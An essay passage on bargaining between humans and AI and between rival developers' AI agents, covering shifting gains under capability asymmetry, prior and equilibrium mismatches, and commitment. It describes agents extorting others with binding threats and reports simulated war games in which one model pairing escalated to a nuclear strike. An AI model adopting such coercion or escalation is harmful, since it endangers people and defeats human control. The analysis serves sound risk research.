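Even a lasting peace might leave humans with very little. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that how two parties divide the gains from cooperation depends on what each could get without an agreement, which may differ from what it had before they met. Suppose cooperation produces 100, and each side gets what it could secure alone plus half of what remains. If both could secure 10 alone, each gets 50. If the AI could secure 80 and humans nothing, the AI gets 90 and humans get 10. The split can change this way without an attack by either side, but humans who expected it would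 have a reason to act while they were still strong.

Some critics think bargaining theory misses the main danger. In a comment on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, Goldstein's post introducing the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader wrote that working out how ants might negotiate with humans is only a small part of the ants' survival problem. This objection is strongest for AI far more capable than people, which Salib and Goldstein exclude. For weaker systems, a more important objection is that the theory assumes an AI consistently pursues stable goals, whereas the models in Payne's games behaved very differently when the story changed.

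### Agents built with different expectations

Rival developers may one day use AI agents to bargain with one another. Even if each agent does exactly what its developer wants, two agents can fail to reach an agreement because their developers built them separately.

Separately trained agents may fail to choose the same equilibrium. Suppose two companies each train agents to play chicken against copies of themselves. One company's agents learn that whoever arrives first gets the prize, and the other's learn that whoever arrives second gets it. Either convention avoids collisions among agents that share it. But if an agent from the first company arrives before one from the second, both attack, and each gets −5 under the payoffs used earlier for chicken.

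The agents also need compatible prior beliefs, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Researchers call this the prior selection problem. Game theorists usually assume that players share the same priors and know that they do. But developers working separately have no reason to give their agents the same priors, particularly about hidden facts such as whether another agent is bluffing.

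Suppose one agent demands a payment from another and threatens serious damage if the target refuses. Paying would cost the target 30, and the damage would cost it 100. The target should pay if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the threat is real. The threatening agent can bind itself to carry out the threat, but carrying it out would hurt both agents, so it threatens only if it expects the target to pay.

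| Chance that the threat is real, according to the target | What the threatening agent thinks the target believes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | The target pays |
| 20% | 20% | There is no threat |
| 20% | 50% | The target refuses, and the damage happens |

In the last row, each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, and both do badly. Unlike the simulated agents with limited reasoning levels, these two could reason perfectly and still fail, because they start from different probabilities. More intelligence might not prevent this, because there may be little evidence about what another agent believes.

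Developers could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance how their agents will turn shared evidence into probabilities. Having the agents report their beliefs would not be enough, because the target would gain by claiming to think the threat was a bluff. Shared beliefs would prevent the damage that happens when the agents misjudge each other, but they would not stop extortion, as the first row shows.

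An agent may also want to commit before the other does. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make partial commitments early, such as a rule for how they will decide later, and leave the details until they have learned more. They can also control whether they can learn what the other has committed to. In a game of chicken, an agent that can't see the other's commitment can't be forced by it to give way, but if both have committed to attacking, they will fight.

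A developer that tests its agent only against copies of that agent could miss all of these problems. In one of Payne's scenarios, a dispute that tests each side's alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against Claude, the crisis escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and the game ended after 19 turns.
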